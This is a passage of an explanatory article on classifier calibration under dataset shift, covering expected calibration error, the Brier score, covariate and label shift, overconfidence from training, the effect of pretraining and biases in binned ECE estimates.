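# Calibration under dataset shift in small task models and large pretrained models

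## What calibration and dataset shift mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers attach a probability to the answer, and people use it to make decisions. For example, a clinic might accept the software's reading of an X-ray at 99% but send one at 60% to a radiologist. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the answers are right. In an example from *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), if a calibrated model gives many patients a 70% chance of having a disease, about 70% of them have it.

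Meteorologists studied calibration decades before machine-learning researchers did. Interest in machine learning rose sharply after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) examined the probabilities that neural networks produce. Much of the work since then concerns dataset shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Calibration usually weakens under shift, which raises the practical question of whether large models with broad prior training keep their calibration better than small models built for one task.

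### From logits to confidence

A neural network that chooses among K classes ends in K raw scores, one per class, called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class k. Take an animal classifier whose logits for one photograph are 2 for dog, 1 for fox and 0 for cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's answer is "dog", and its confidence is the largest of the probabilities, 0.67.

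If all three logits double, the answer is still "dog" but the confidence rises to 0.87. The answer is the class with the largest logit, and the confidence depends on the gaps between the logits. Temperature scaling, a common fix for miscalibration, divides all logits by one fitted number, so it can change the confidence without changing any answer.

Softmax ensures only that the outputs are positive and sum to one. To find out whether a model is right two times in three when its confidence is 0.67, we have to compare its predictions with correct labels.

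### The definition of calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the class the model picks, $\hat{P}$ for its confidence and $Y$ for the true class. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. For example, we expect 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 to be correct.

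This is top-label calibration, because it concerns only the class the model picks. Full calibration requires every probability in the list to match the frequency of its class. A model's 0.67 for "dog" could be correct on average while its split of the remaining 0.33 between fox and cat is badly wrong. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that this could matter in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may be the one with severe consequences. Top-label calibration is still the most common form, and "calibration" without a qualifier usually refers to it.

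Calibration differs from accuracy. Lane imagines a set with two equally common classes and a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 50%. This classifier is perfectly calibrated over the set as a whole, but it is useless. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so a single prediction shows little about it, since the answer is either right or wrong.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

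Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and nobody can check the definition directly on a finite test set. Researchers usually sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence instead. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence (the answers are right less often than the confidence implies), and points above it mean underconfidence. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few predictions.

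Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and takes the size of the bins into account. With n predictions in M bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, acc is the share of them that is right, and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions on in-distribution data, which comes from the same source as its training data. It then makes another 100 predictions on shifted data, with the same confidences.

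| Confidence | Predictions | Right, in-distribution | Right, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| 0.7 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 20 (50%) |

On the in-distribution data, the first bin is exactly calibrated. In the second, which holds 40% of the predictions, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1, so ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. On the shifted data, they differ by 0.2 in both bins, so ECE is 0.20. The confidences are the same in both cases, so the increase in ECE comes entirely from the drop in accuracy.

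ECE has no sign, so it cannot distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The confidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is positive when a model is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident. In the example, average confidence is 0.82 and accuracy drops from 0.78 to 0.62, so the gap rises from +0.04 to +0.20. These gaps equal the ECE values only because neither bin is underconfident. If 50 predictions at 0.9 confidence and 50 at 0.7 were each right 80% of the time, the gap would be zero because the two errors cancel, but ECE would be 0.10 because it averages their absolute values. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

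### The Brier score

The Brier score compares the whole list of probabilities with what happened. For one prediction, Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, gives it as

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (y_k - p_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The score of a model is the average over all predictions, and lower is better. This version runs from 0 to 2. Lane divides by the number of classes, as do Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* With 1,000 classes that makes every score a thousand times smaller, so Brier scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

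The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property. A model that returns the overall class frequencies for every input can reach an ECE of zero, as Ovadia and colleagues observe, although its output carries no information about any particular input. The average Brier score also splits into parts:

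$$\text{Brier score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. Discrimination is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. Uncertainty depends only on the class frequencies, so it is the same for every model on a given test set.

If the two classes in the worked example are equally common, and the model's picks and errors are spread evenly over both, the Brier score is 0.308 on the in-distribution data and 0.532 on the shifted data. Splitting the score shows that miscalibration rises from 0.008 to 0.080, discrimination falls from 0.200 to 0.048, and uncertainty stays at 0.5. About two thirds of the deterioration is therefore lost discrimination, which adjusting the confidence level alone would not restore. The shifted score is worse than the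 0.5 that a constant answer of 50% would get, although the model is still right 62% of the time.

### Three kinds of shift

Calibration is defined with respect to a particular distribution of inputs and labels. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, infers from this that a classifier is unlikely to remain well calibrated across different distributions. Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the data the classifier is used on. Dataset shift means that P and Q differ, which can happen in several ways.

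The inputs may change while the relation between input and label stays the same. A road camera that worked in clear weather meets fog; a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, but the pixels look different. Statisticians call this covariate shift:

$$P(X) \neq Q(X), \qquad P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X)$$

The class frequencies may change instead, while each class looks the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January there is an outbreak. Pneumonia looks on an X-ray as it did in August, but many more patients have it. This is label shift:

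$$P(Y) \neq Q(Y), \qquad P(X \mid Y) = Q(X \mid Y)$$

The difference between the two assumptions matters in practice. Lipton and colleagues consider a case where the detector's only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is usually weak evidence of pneumonia, but it becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic. The correct probability of pneumonia given a cough therefore rises, so a method that assumes covariate shift is wrong to treat that probability as fixed.

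The test data may also contain new subtypes of known classes. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gives the example of a model that has learned "dog" only from poodles and terriers and is then shown a Dalmatian. The list of classes is unchanged, and a Dalmatian counts as a dog under both P and Q, so one can treat this as a covariate shift, though an extreme one because the training data contain no Dalmatians.

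Real-world shifts often combine these kinds. A satellite-image model may receive photographs from later years with a different balance of world regions. In the extreme case, none of the classes on the list is right, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a letter. Accuracy and calibration are then meaningless, so Ovadia and colleagues examine whether confidence is low on such inputs.

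### Test sets that recur

Most image studies start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. A typical experiment trains or fine-tunes a model on ImageNet and then tests it on one or more variants. The last entry below is a separate collection that also includes data other than photographs.

- ImageNet-C: Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, apply 15 types of computer-generated damage, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity.
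- ImageNet-V2: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-A: Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gathered 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that a common image network, ResNet-50, gets wrong.
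- WILDS: Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, among them new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and new writers of product reviews.

These sets test different things. ImageNet-C lets the analyst raise the severity of the corruption step by step and measure how far confidence and accuracy diverge, but the corruption is artificial. ImageNet-V2 involves no deliberate change. ImageNet-A is biased against ResNet-50, because Hendrycks and colleagues discarded every image to which either of their two ResNet-50 classifiers gave the correct class more than 15% probability. ResNet-50's low accuracy on ImageNet-A is thus a product of the selection, and comparing it with a very different network on this set is unfair.

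WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, separates two kinds of dataset shift. In the first, the test data come from places or sources absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no training slides. In the second, every group in the test data also appears in training but in different proportions, and performance is usually measured on the group where the model does worst. Some WILDS datasets combine both kinds.

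### Small task models and pretrained models

A small task model is a model of modest size trained only, or almost only, on labelled examples of one task. An example is a 20-layer image network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A pretrained model is first trained on broad data. Developers then either use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Some image models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text, can classify ImageNet photographs without fine-tuning, given only the class names. Large language models, which learn from large collections of text and answer questions in words, are also pretrained models.

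Whether a network is a task model or a pretrained model depends on how it is used as well as on the network itself. An image network trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet classes is a task model, although it is not small compared with the networks typically trained on CIFAR-10. If the same network is fine-tuned on chest X-rays, it is a pretrained model.

Comparisons between the two groups are therefore easy to misread. A typical pretrained model has more parameters than a typical task model and has seen a wider range of data. It is often more accurate and often has a different architecture. Any of these differences could affect calibration, and comparing one small task model with one large pretrained model cannot show which did. For this reason, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) treat model size, the amount of pretraining, architecture and accuracy as separate factors in *Revisiting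 the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a model can have a smaller gap just because it is more accurate. Suppose two models both have an average confidence of 0.82 on shifted data, but one is right 62% of the time and the other 74%. Their gaps are 0.20 and 0.08. The second model is better calibrated on average only because it makes fewer mistakes. Its confidence has responded to the shift no more than the first model's has.

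## Why confidence stops matching accuracy when inputs change

A model is calibrated at confidence 0.8 if 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. That 80% is an average over answers that may differ widely in how likely they are to be right, so it depends on the mix of easier and harder inputs in the data. If the mix changes, calibration can fail even though the model is the same. Calibration can also fail because some classes become more or less common, or because the new inputs are unlike anything in the training data. The usual way of training neural networks tends to make them overconfident even before any shift occurs.

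### A changed mixture of inputs

Suppose a classifier of skin photographs gives confidence 0.8 to both sharp and blurred pictures, but is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones. The validation data contain two sharp pictures for every blurred one, so accuracy at this confidence is (2 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8, and the model is calibrated. A second clinic uses the same model, and the relation between picture and diagnosis is the same there, but its worse camera produces one sharp picture for every two blurred ones. Accuracy falls to (0.9 + 2 × 0.6) / 3 = 0.7, which leaves a confidence gap of +0.10.

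If a share w of the pictures is sharp, the gap is

$$0.8 - \bigl(0.9\,w + 0.6\,(1-w)\bigr) = 0.2 - 0.3\,w$$

The gap is zero only at w = 2/3. It reaches +0.2 if every picture is blurred and −0.1 if every picture is sharp, so a changed mixture can cause underconfidence as easily as overconfidence. Overconfidence is more common in published tests, probably because researchers mostly study shifts that make inputs harder.

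The model in this example is vulnerable because it gives sharp and blurred pictures the same confidence. If it instead gave sharp pictures 0.9 and blurred ones 0.6, it would be calibrated under any mixture of the two. More generally, a model that gives the true conditional probability for each input stays calibrated under every covariate shift, because covariate shift does not change those probabilities. Pampari and Ermon (2020) make this point in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, then consider a more realistic case by training a small network on a finite sample. The network does not learn the true relationship, and recalibrating it on the original data gives a different result from recalibrating it on the new data.

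Knowing the true probability of every input is sufficient but not necessary. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derive the exact condition under which a covariate shift leaves calibration unchanged. Let r(X) be the true probability that the model's answer to input X is right, and let P and Q be the old and new distributions. For top-label calibration, the condition is that at every confidence level s

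$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[r(X) \mid \hat{P} = s\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\bigl[r(X) \mid \hat{P} = s\bigr]$$

For confidence to keep matching accuracy after a shift, inputs that receive the same confidence must have the same average chance of being right as before. For the skin photographs, this average falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so the condition fails.

Dong and colleagues also construct a case that meets this condition. The input is a single number x, which centres on −0.5 in the old data and +0.5 in the new. The model gives class one the probability 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. Both curves are symmetric around zero, so the model gives −1 and +1 the same probability, 0.75, and both have a true probability of 0.5. The shift makes +1 more common and −1 less common, but the average true probability for inputs given 0.75 remains 0.5. The model is as badly calibrated after the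 shift as it was before, so the condition preserves whatever calibration error a model already has.

This condition is hard to check in practice because nobody knows the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues estimate them with an additional output layer trained on labelled data from the old distribution. The estimate is likely to be least accurate where the new inputs differ most from the old ones, which is also where it is most needed.

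### Changed class frequencies

Under label shift, even a model that gives the true probabilities needs correcting, because the probabilities themselves change. If each class still looks the same, the size of the change follows from Bayes' theorem. The old probability of class y given input x is

$$p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and the new one has the same form with the new class frequencies. The factor p(x|y) is common to both, so dividing one equation by the other removes it:

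$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their sum to add up to one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed adjusting a trained classifier this way in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. The derivation requires p(x|y) to stay fixed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the same formula, but one line of its derivation holds p(y|x) fixed instead, in which case the classifier's outputs would need no correction.

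Suppose a model trained on data in which half the patients had a disease gives a new patient a 0.8 probability of having it. In the population where doctors now use the model, only 10% have the disease. Correcting for this difference gives disease a weight of 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 and health a weight of 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. The corrected probability of disease is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, so the correction changes the more likely diagnosis from ill to healthy as well as changing the confidence.

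The average over all answers can hide this error completely. Suppose the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and correctly classifies 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones.

| Model's answer | Confidence | Right at 50% prevalence | Right at 10% prevalence | Share of answers at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.8 | 80% | 31% | 26% |
| Healthy | 0.8 | 80% | 97% | 74% |
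| All answers | 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 100% |

At 10% prevalence the confidence gap is zero, and so is top-label ECE, because all predictions fall into one bin with 80% accuracy. Yet more than two thirds of the patients the model classifies as ill are healthy. The analyst sees this problem only by looking at each class separately.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, tested whether even an ideal classifier's uncertainty estimates become unreliable when class frequencies change. They simulated three classes whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and used the best possible classifier for the original data. For each input, they built a set of classes meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Over 1,000 repetitions on the shifted data, the sets did not contain the right class at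 the chosen rate. Weighting the calibration data by the ratio of new to old class frequencies restored that rate.

Shifts in prevalence are common in medicine, where development data often cont a higher share of ill patients than a clinic sees. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines 30 medical image classification tasks and finds that a change in prevalence can cause poor calibration. It can also cause poor decisions, because a decision threshold chosen on the development data no longer suits the new population. Correcting for the shift is easy once the new frequencies are known, but the correction assumes that the disease looks the same as before. An outbreak of a new strain that looks different on X-rays would break that assumption.

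### Inputs unlike the training data

Reweighting helps only with kinds of input that the training data already contain. For a new kind of input, the training data do not determine what the model should output. The softmax function does not ensure that confidence then drops to the level of a guess, because the gaps between the logits determine confidence and can be large even for an input that resembles no training example.

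Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks the confidence far from the data is close to its maximum. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers as they are. A network that combines ReLUs with linear layers divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof then takes four steps:

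1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that has left a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them.
3. In that last region the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest ⟨v_k, x⟩ leads every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α.
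4. As the margin grows without limit, softmax brings the confidence of that class as close to 1 as one likes.

With two classes and a margin of 0.5 at α = 1, for example, the confidence is 0.62. At α = 10, the margin is about 5 and the confidence is 0.993. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and trained networks hardly ever have such weights. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not prevent the effect, because a larger α offsets the division. The effect comes from the way the logits grow, and Hein and colleagues also show that a radial basis function network, whose logits fade with distance from the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

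It is less clear how far the theorem applies to realistic shifts. Pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images.

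Their tests on ordinary images are more informative, and show that confidence fell on unfamiliar inputs but stayed far too high. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, where it was right 91% of the time. Its average confidence was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, 0.74 on classrooms and 0.83 on noise. None of these inputs belongs to any of the ten classes, so a model with no basis for choosing between them would give each class 0.1.

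Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar decline across eight datasets, including sketches of ImageNet classes and product reviews. They measured how unusual the new data were by how well a simple model could learn to distinguish them from the training data. As the inputs became more unusual, the networks' predictions moved closer to a constant prediction, which for classifiers is roughly the class frequencies in the training data.

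To explain this, Kang and colleagues looked inside smaller networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10. Training shapes the later layers to respond to patterns in the training data. Unusual inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the network's built-in constants determine most of the output. Those constants produce an output close to the class frequencies. This behavior has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (inputs deliberately altered to fool the network), and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when it holds.

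The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of shift. Hein and colleagues keep increasing the input values, which eventually produces large logits. Rotating a digit or replacing a photograph with a sketch changes the content but keeps the pixel values within their usual range, and the signal inside the network tends to weaken. The second result better describes everyday shifts.

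The theorem also does not carry over directly to transformers, the architecture of most large pretrained models. Transformers contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network for each input, so their logits are not piecewise linear. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input lies from the training data. Without that step, some training sets make the output of a comparable network grow indefinitely. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, which is not how developers train classifiers. A bound on the logits also does not guarantee low confidence, because with two classes a difference of 5 between the logits is enough for 99.3% confidence.

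### When confidence falls too little

Confidence usually falls under shift, and the effect on calibration depends on how much it falls relative to accuracy. Suppose average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80 while accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.65. The confidence gap then widens from +0.02 to +0.15, although the model has become less confident. Someone monitoring only a deployed model's confidence, which requires no labels, would notice a change but underestimate the loss of accuracy. If accuracy had fallen only to 0.85, the same drop in confidence would have left the model underconfident. A model that starts out underconfident, as some large image models do, may even become better calibrated at first as its accuracy drops.

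### Training that keeps raising confidence

Developers usually train classifiers to maximise the log-likelihood by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. Like the Brier score, this loss is strictly proper, so with unlimited data the true probabilities would minimise it. But once a network classifies every example in a finite training set correctly, scaling up all its logits always lowers the loss.

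For the animal classifier with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41 if "dog" is correct. Doubling the logits reduces the loss to 0.14, and multiplying them by five reduces it to 0.007. Once the network classifies all training examples correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by making the logits larger.

Rising confidence eventually increases a model's loss on new data. Suppose a two-class model is right 90% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence. Its average log loss is 0.33 at confidence 0.9, 0.47 at 0.99 and 0.69 at 0.999. Accuracy is 90% in all three cases, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will not notice the increase in loss.

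Guo and colleagues observed this in 2017 in a 110-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Halfway through training they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and both the error and the loss on test data dropped sharply. The test loss then rose again because the network's probabilities became worse, even though its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

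They also found that larger networks were worse calibrated. In networks of the same type trained on CIFAR-100, ECE rose substantially when they added layers, and also when they kept 14 layers and made each one wider. A 5-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9%, against 16.5% for the 110-layer network. They attribute this to a larger network's ability to fit the training set more closely, which lowers its training loss and makes it more confident on average.

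Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened with network size, and also when they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or added batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up training. They write that they "cannot claim causality". Their 152-layer network for recognising house numbers, trained on about 600,000 images, had an error of only 2% and an ECE of 0.4%, so depth alone does not ruin calibration. Most of their networks learned a single task from scratch, so the finding about size is weak evidence about large models with broad pretraining. Minderer and colleagues later re-examined that finding with newer image models.

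Current models still grow more confident as training continues. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked an image network on CIFAR-10, an image transformer on CIFAR-100 and the language model Llama3-8B during fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They examined the CIFAR-10 network in detail after 40, 60 and 200 passes over the data. Accuracy was lowest and ECE highest after 40 passes, and ECE was lowest after 60. By the end of training at 200, almost no low-confidence examples remained.

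This overconfidence exists without any shift, but large logits also make confidence less responsive to shift. Suppose a corruption halves the margin between the logits in a two-class model. Confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73 if the original margin was 2, but only from 0.99995 to 0.993 if it was 10. Correcting confidence on the original data does not solve the problem, since Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration there does not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. They also found that doubling the number of filters in a network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium to strong shift.

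### What pretraining could change

Pretraining gives a network different starting weights, and Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, work out what this changes in a simple case. They consider logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, on training inputs that do not vary in every possible direction. All the photographs might have been taken by day, for instance. Training from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

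$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the initial weights that lies in directions in which the training data never vary. Training cannot change this part, because each step is a combination of training inputs. For example, if a randomly initialized model and a pretrained model are both trained only on daytime photographs, they give the same outputs on daytime photographs. On a photograph taken at night, the second term adds a random amount to the randomly initialized model's logits, but it may add something useful to the pretrained model's. The theorem describes the weights, so it applies to confidence as well as accuracy.

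Experiments with deep networks support the same conclusion, though they measured only accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how much more accurate pretrained models are on shifted data than their accuracy on the original data would predict. The gain was substantial on ImageNet pictures that were upside down or had an unfamiliar tint. It was close to zero when only the class frequencies changed, and when tint was correlated with class in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. None of 55 pretrained models, the largest with a billion parameters, gained more than 1.8 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, where the new photographs look much like the old ones.

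Broad pretraining is most likely to help calibration when the new inputs are of a kind found in the pretraining data but not in the task data. Even then, higher accuracy reduces overconfidence only if confidence rises by less. When the inputs are familiar but their mixture has changed, pretraining helps only if it improves the probabilities for individual inputs, for example by letting the model distinguish sharp pictures from blurred ones that it would otherwise treat alike. Pretraining cannot make up for changed class frequencies, since even a perfect model of the old data gives the wrong probabilities for the new population.

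Pretraining does not remove the incentive to enlarge the logits either, because fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss. Xie and colleagues saw ECE rise in Llama3-8B during fine-tuning, after very broad pretraining. A pretrained model may still be less overconfident than one trained from scratch if it needs fewer passes over the task data and its developers stop early, but the shorter training would then be the direct cause.

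## How the choice of measure can change which model looks better

When a large pretrained model is compared with a small task model, the large one is usually more accurate. Accuracy affects all the common measures of calibration, either through their definitions or through how analysts estimate them. Two analysts can therefore examine the same predictions and disagree about which model is better calibrated.

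Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, isolate the effect of accuracy with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with frequency a. They use a Brier score that compares confidence only with whether the answer was right, so that

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{BS} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

If a model's confidence stays at q = 0.9 for every answer, an increase in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.85 lowers ECE from 0.20 to 0.05 and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.13. The model is better calibrated because 0.9 is now closer to its actual accuracy, but its confidence still cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong.

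Yang and colleagues then compared small language models with versions six to ten times as large. They adjusted for accuracy in several ways, and in some settings up to 53% of the rankings reversed. One adjustment gives the more accurate model's wrong answers extra weight until its accuracy equals that of the weaker model, which distorts its measured calibration. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time at confidence 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 70% accuracy its ECE is 0.20. It would then rank below a model that is right 70% of the time at confidence 0.75. Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong has a similar drawback, because it also selects answers by whether they are correct. The reversals therefore show how much the rankings depend on accuracy, but not that the smaller models are better calibrated.

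### Two biases in binned ECE

Even for a single model, binned ECE can be too low or too high. It can be too low because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 80% of the time. Confidence is off by 0.08 in both halves, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

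Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They showed that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In practice the effect is smaller. They recalibrated an ImageNet network and tested it on 25,000 images. The calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Part of this increase may come from a second bias, which finer bins make worse, rather than from error that the wider bins hid.

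This sampling bias inflates ECE when bins hold few predictions. If a calibrated model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.8, we expect eight to be right, but seven or nine is common. ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, so chance deviations never cancel across bins. At this confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.10 with ten predictions per bin and about 0.01 with 1,000. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences and computed ECE from 200 predictions in 15 bins. Across a million repetitions, ECE was consistently well above zero.

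Minderer and colleagues derived the size of the sampling bias for a version of ECE that squares the difference in each bin. For a bin with n predictions it is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\bigl(V[A] + V[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

where C is the confidence of a prediction, and A is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula follows from the fact that the expected square of a noisy quantity is its squared mean plus its variance. Here the noisy quantity is the bin's average confidence minus its share of right answers. Its mean is the true gap and its variance is V[C − A]/n, which expands into the three terms.

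V[A], the variance of correctness, equals a(1 − a) in a bin with accuracy a. It peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and falls to about 0.05 at 95%. V[C], the variance of confidence within the bin, is small if the bin is narrow. Cov[C, A] is positive if right answers in the bin tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A sample with more right answers than expected then also tends to have higher average confidence, so the two deviations partly cancel.

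Above 50% accuracy, a more accurate model has a smaller V[A] and therefore a smaller bias. Minderer and colleagues add that a more accurate model's confidence tends to correlate more strongly with correctness, which reduces the bias further. In a calibrated bin of 100 predictions, V[A] alone produces a typical spurious gap of 0.022 at 95% accuracy and 0.049 at 60%, so the less accurate model looks worse calibrated even though neither model has calibration error.

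The same bias can exaggerate the effect of dataset shift, because accuracy falls and shifted test sets are often smaller. Minderer and colleagues use 100 equally filled bins, so their 40,000 ImageNet test images give 400 predictions per bin, but the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A give only 75. A calibrated bin with 50% accuracy would show an average gap of about 0.02 with 400 predictions and 0.05 with 75.

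### A trend that reverses with the number of bins

Minderer and colleagues found that the sampling bias can change a study's conclusion. They fine-tuned BiT (Big Transfer) models, a family of convolutional image networks, on ImageNet and applied temperature scaling. The models differed in size and in the amount and duration of pretraining. After scaling, ECE had a nearly linear relation to classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the relation was positive or negative. Adding bins raises ECE most for the less accurate models, so more accurate models can look worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with many.

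Their remedy is to consider ECE and classification error together. The ranking by ECE alone often changed depending on how ECE was estimated, but the set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed.

Which model looks better can also depend on whether bins have equal width or hold equal numbers of predictions, and on whether the analyst checks each class separately. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) ranked ten models per dataset under many such variants. The average correlation between rankings (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated) was between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.11 and 0.35 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ten models shared one architecture and probably differed little, so their rankings were more likely to disagree than rankings of very different models would be.

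No fixed number of bins solves the problem. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the two biases combined. The number of bins that minimises it grows with the cube root of the test set's size, and halving the bound takes eight times as many examples. Better estimators help more:

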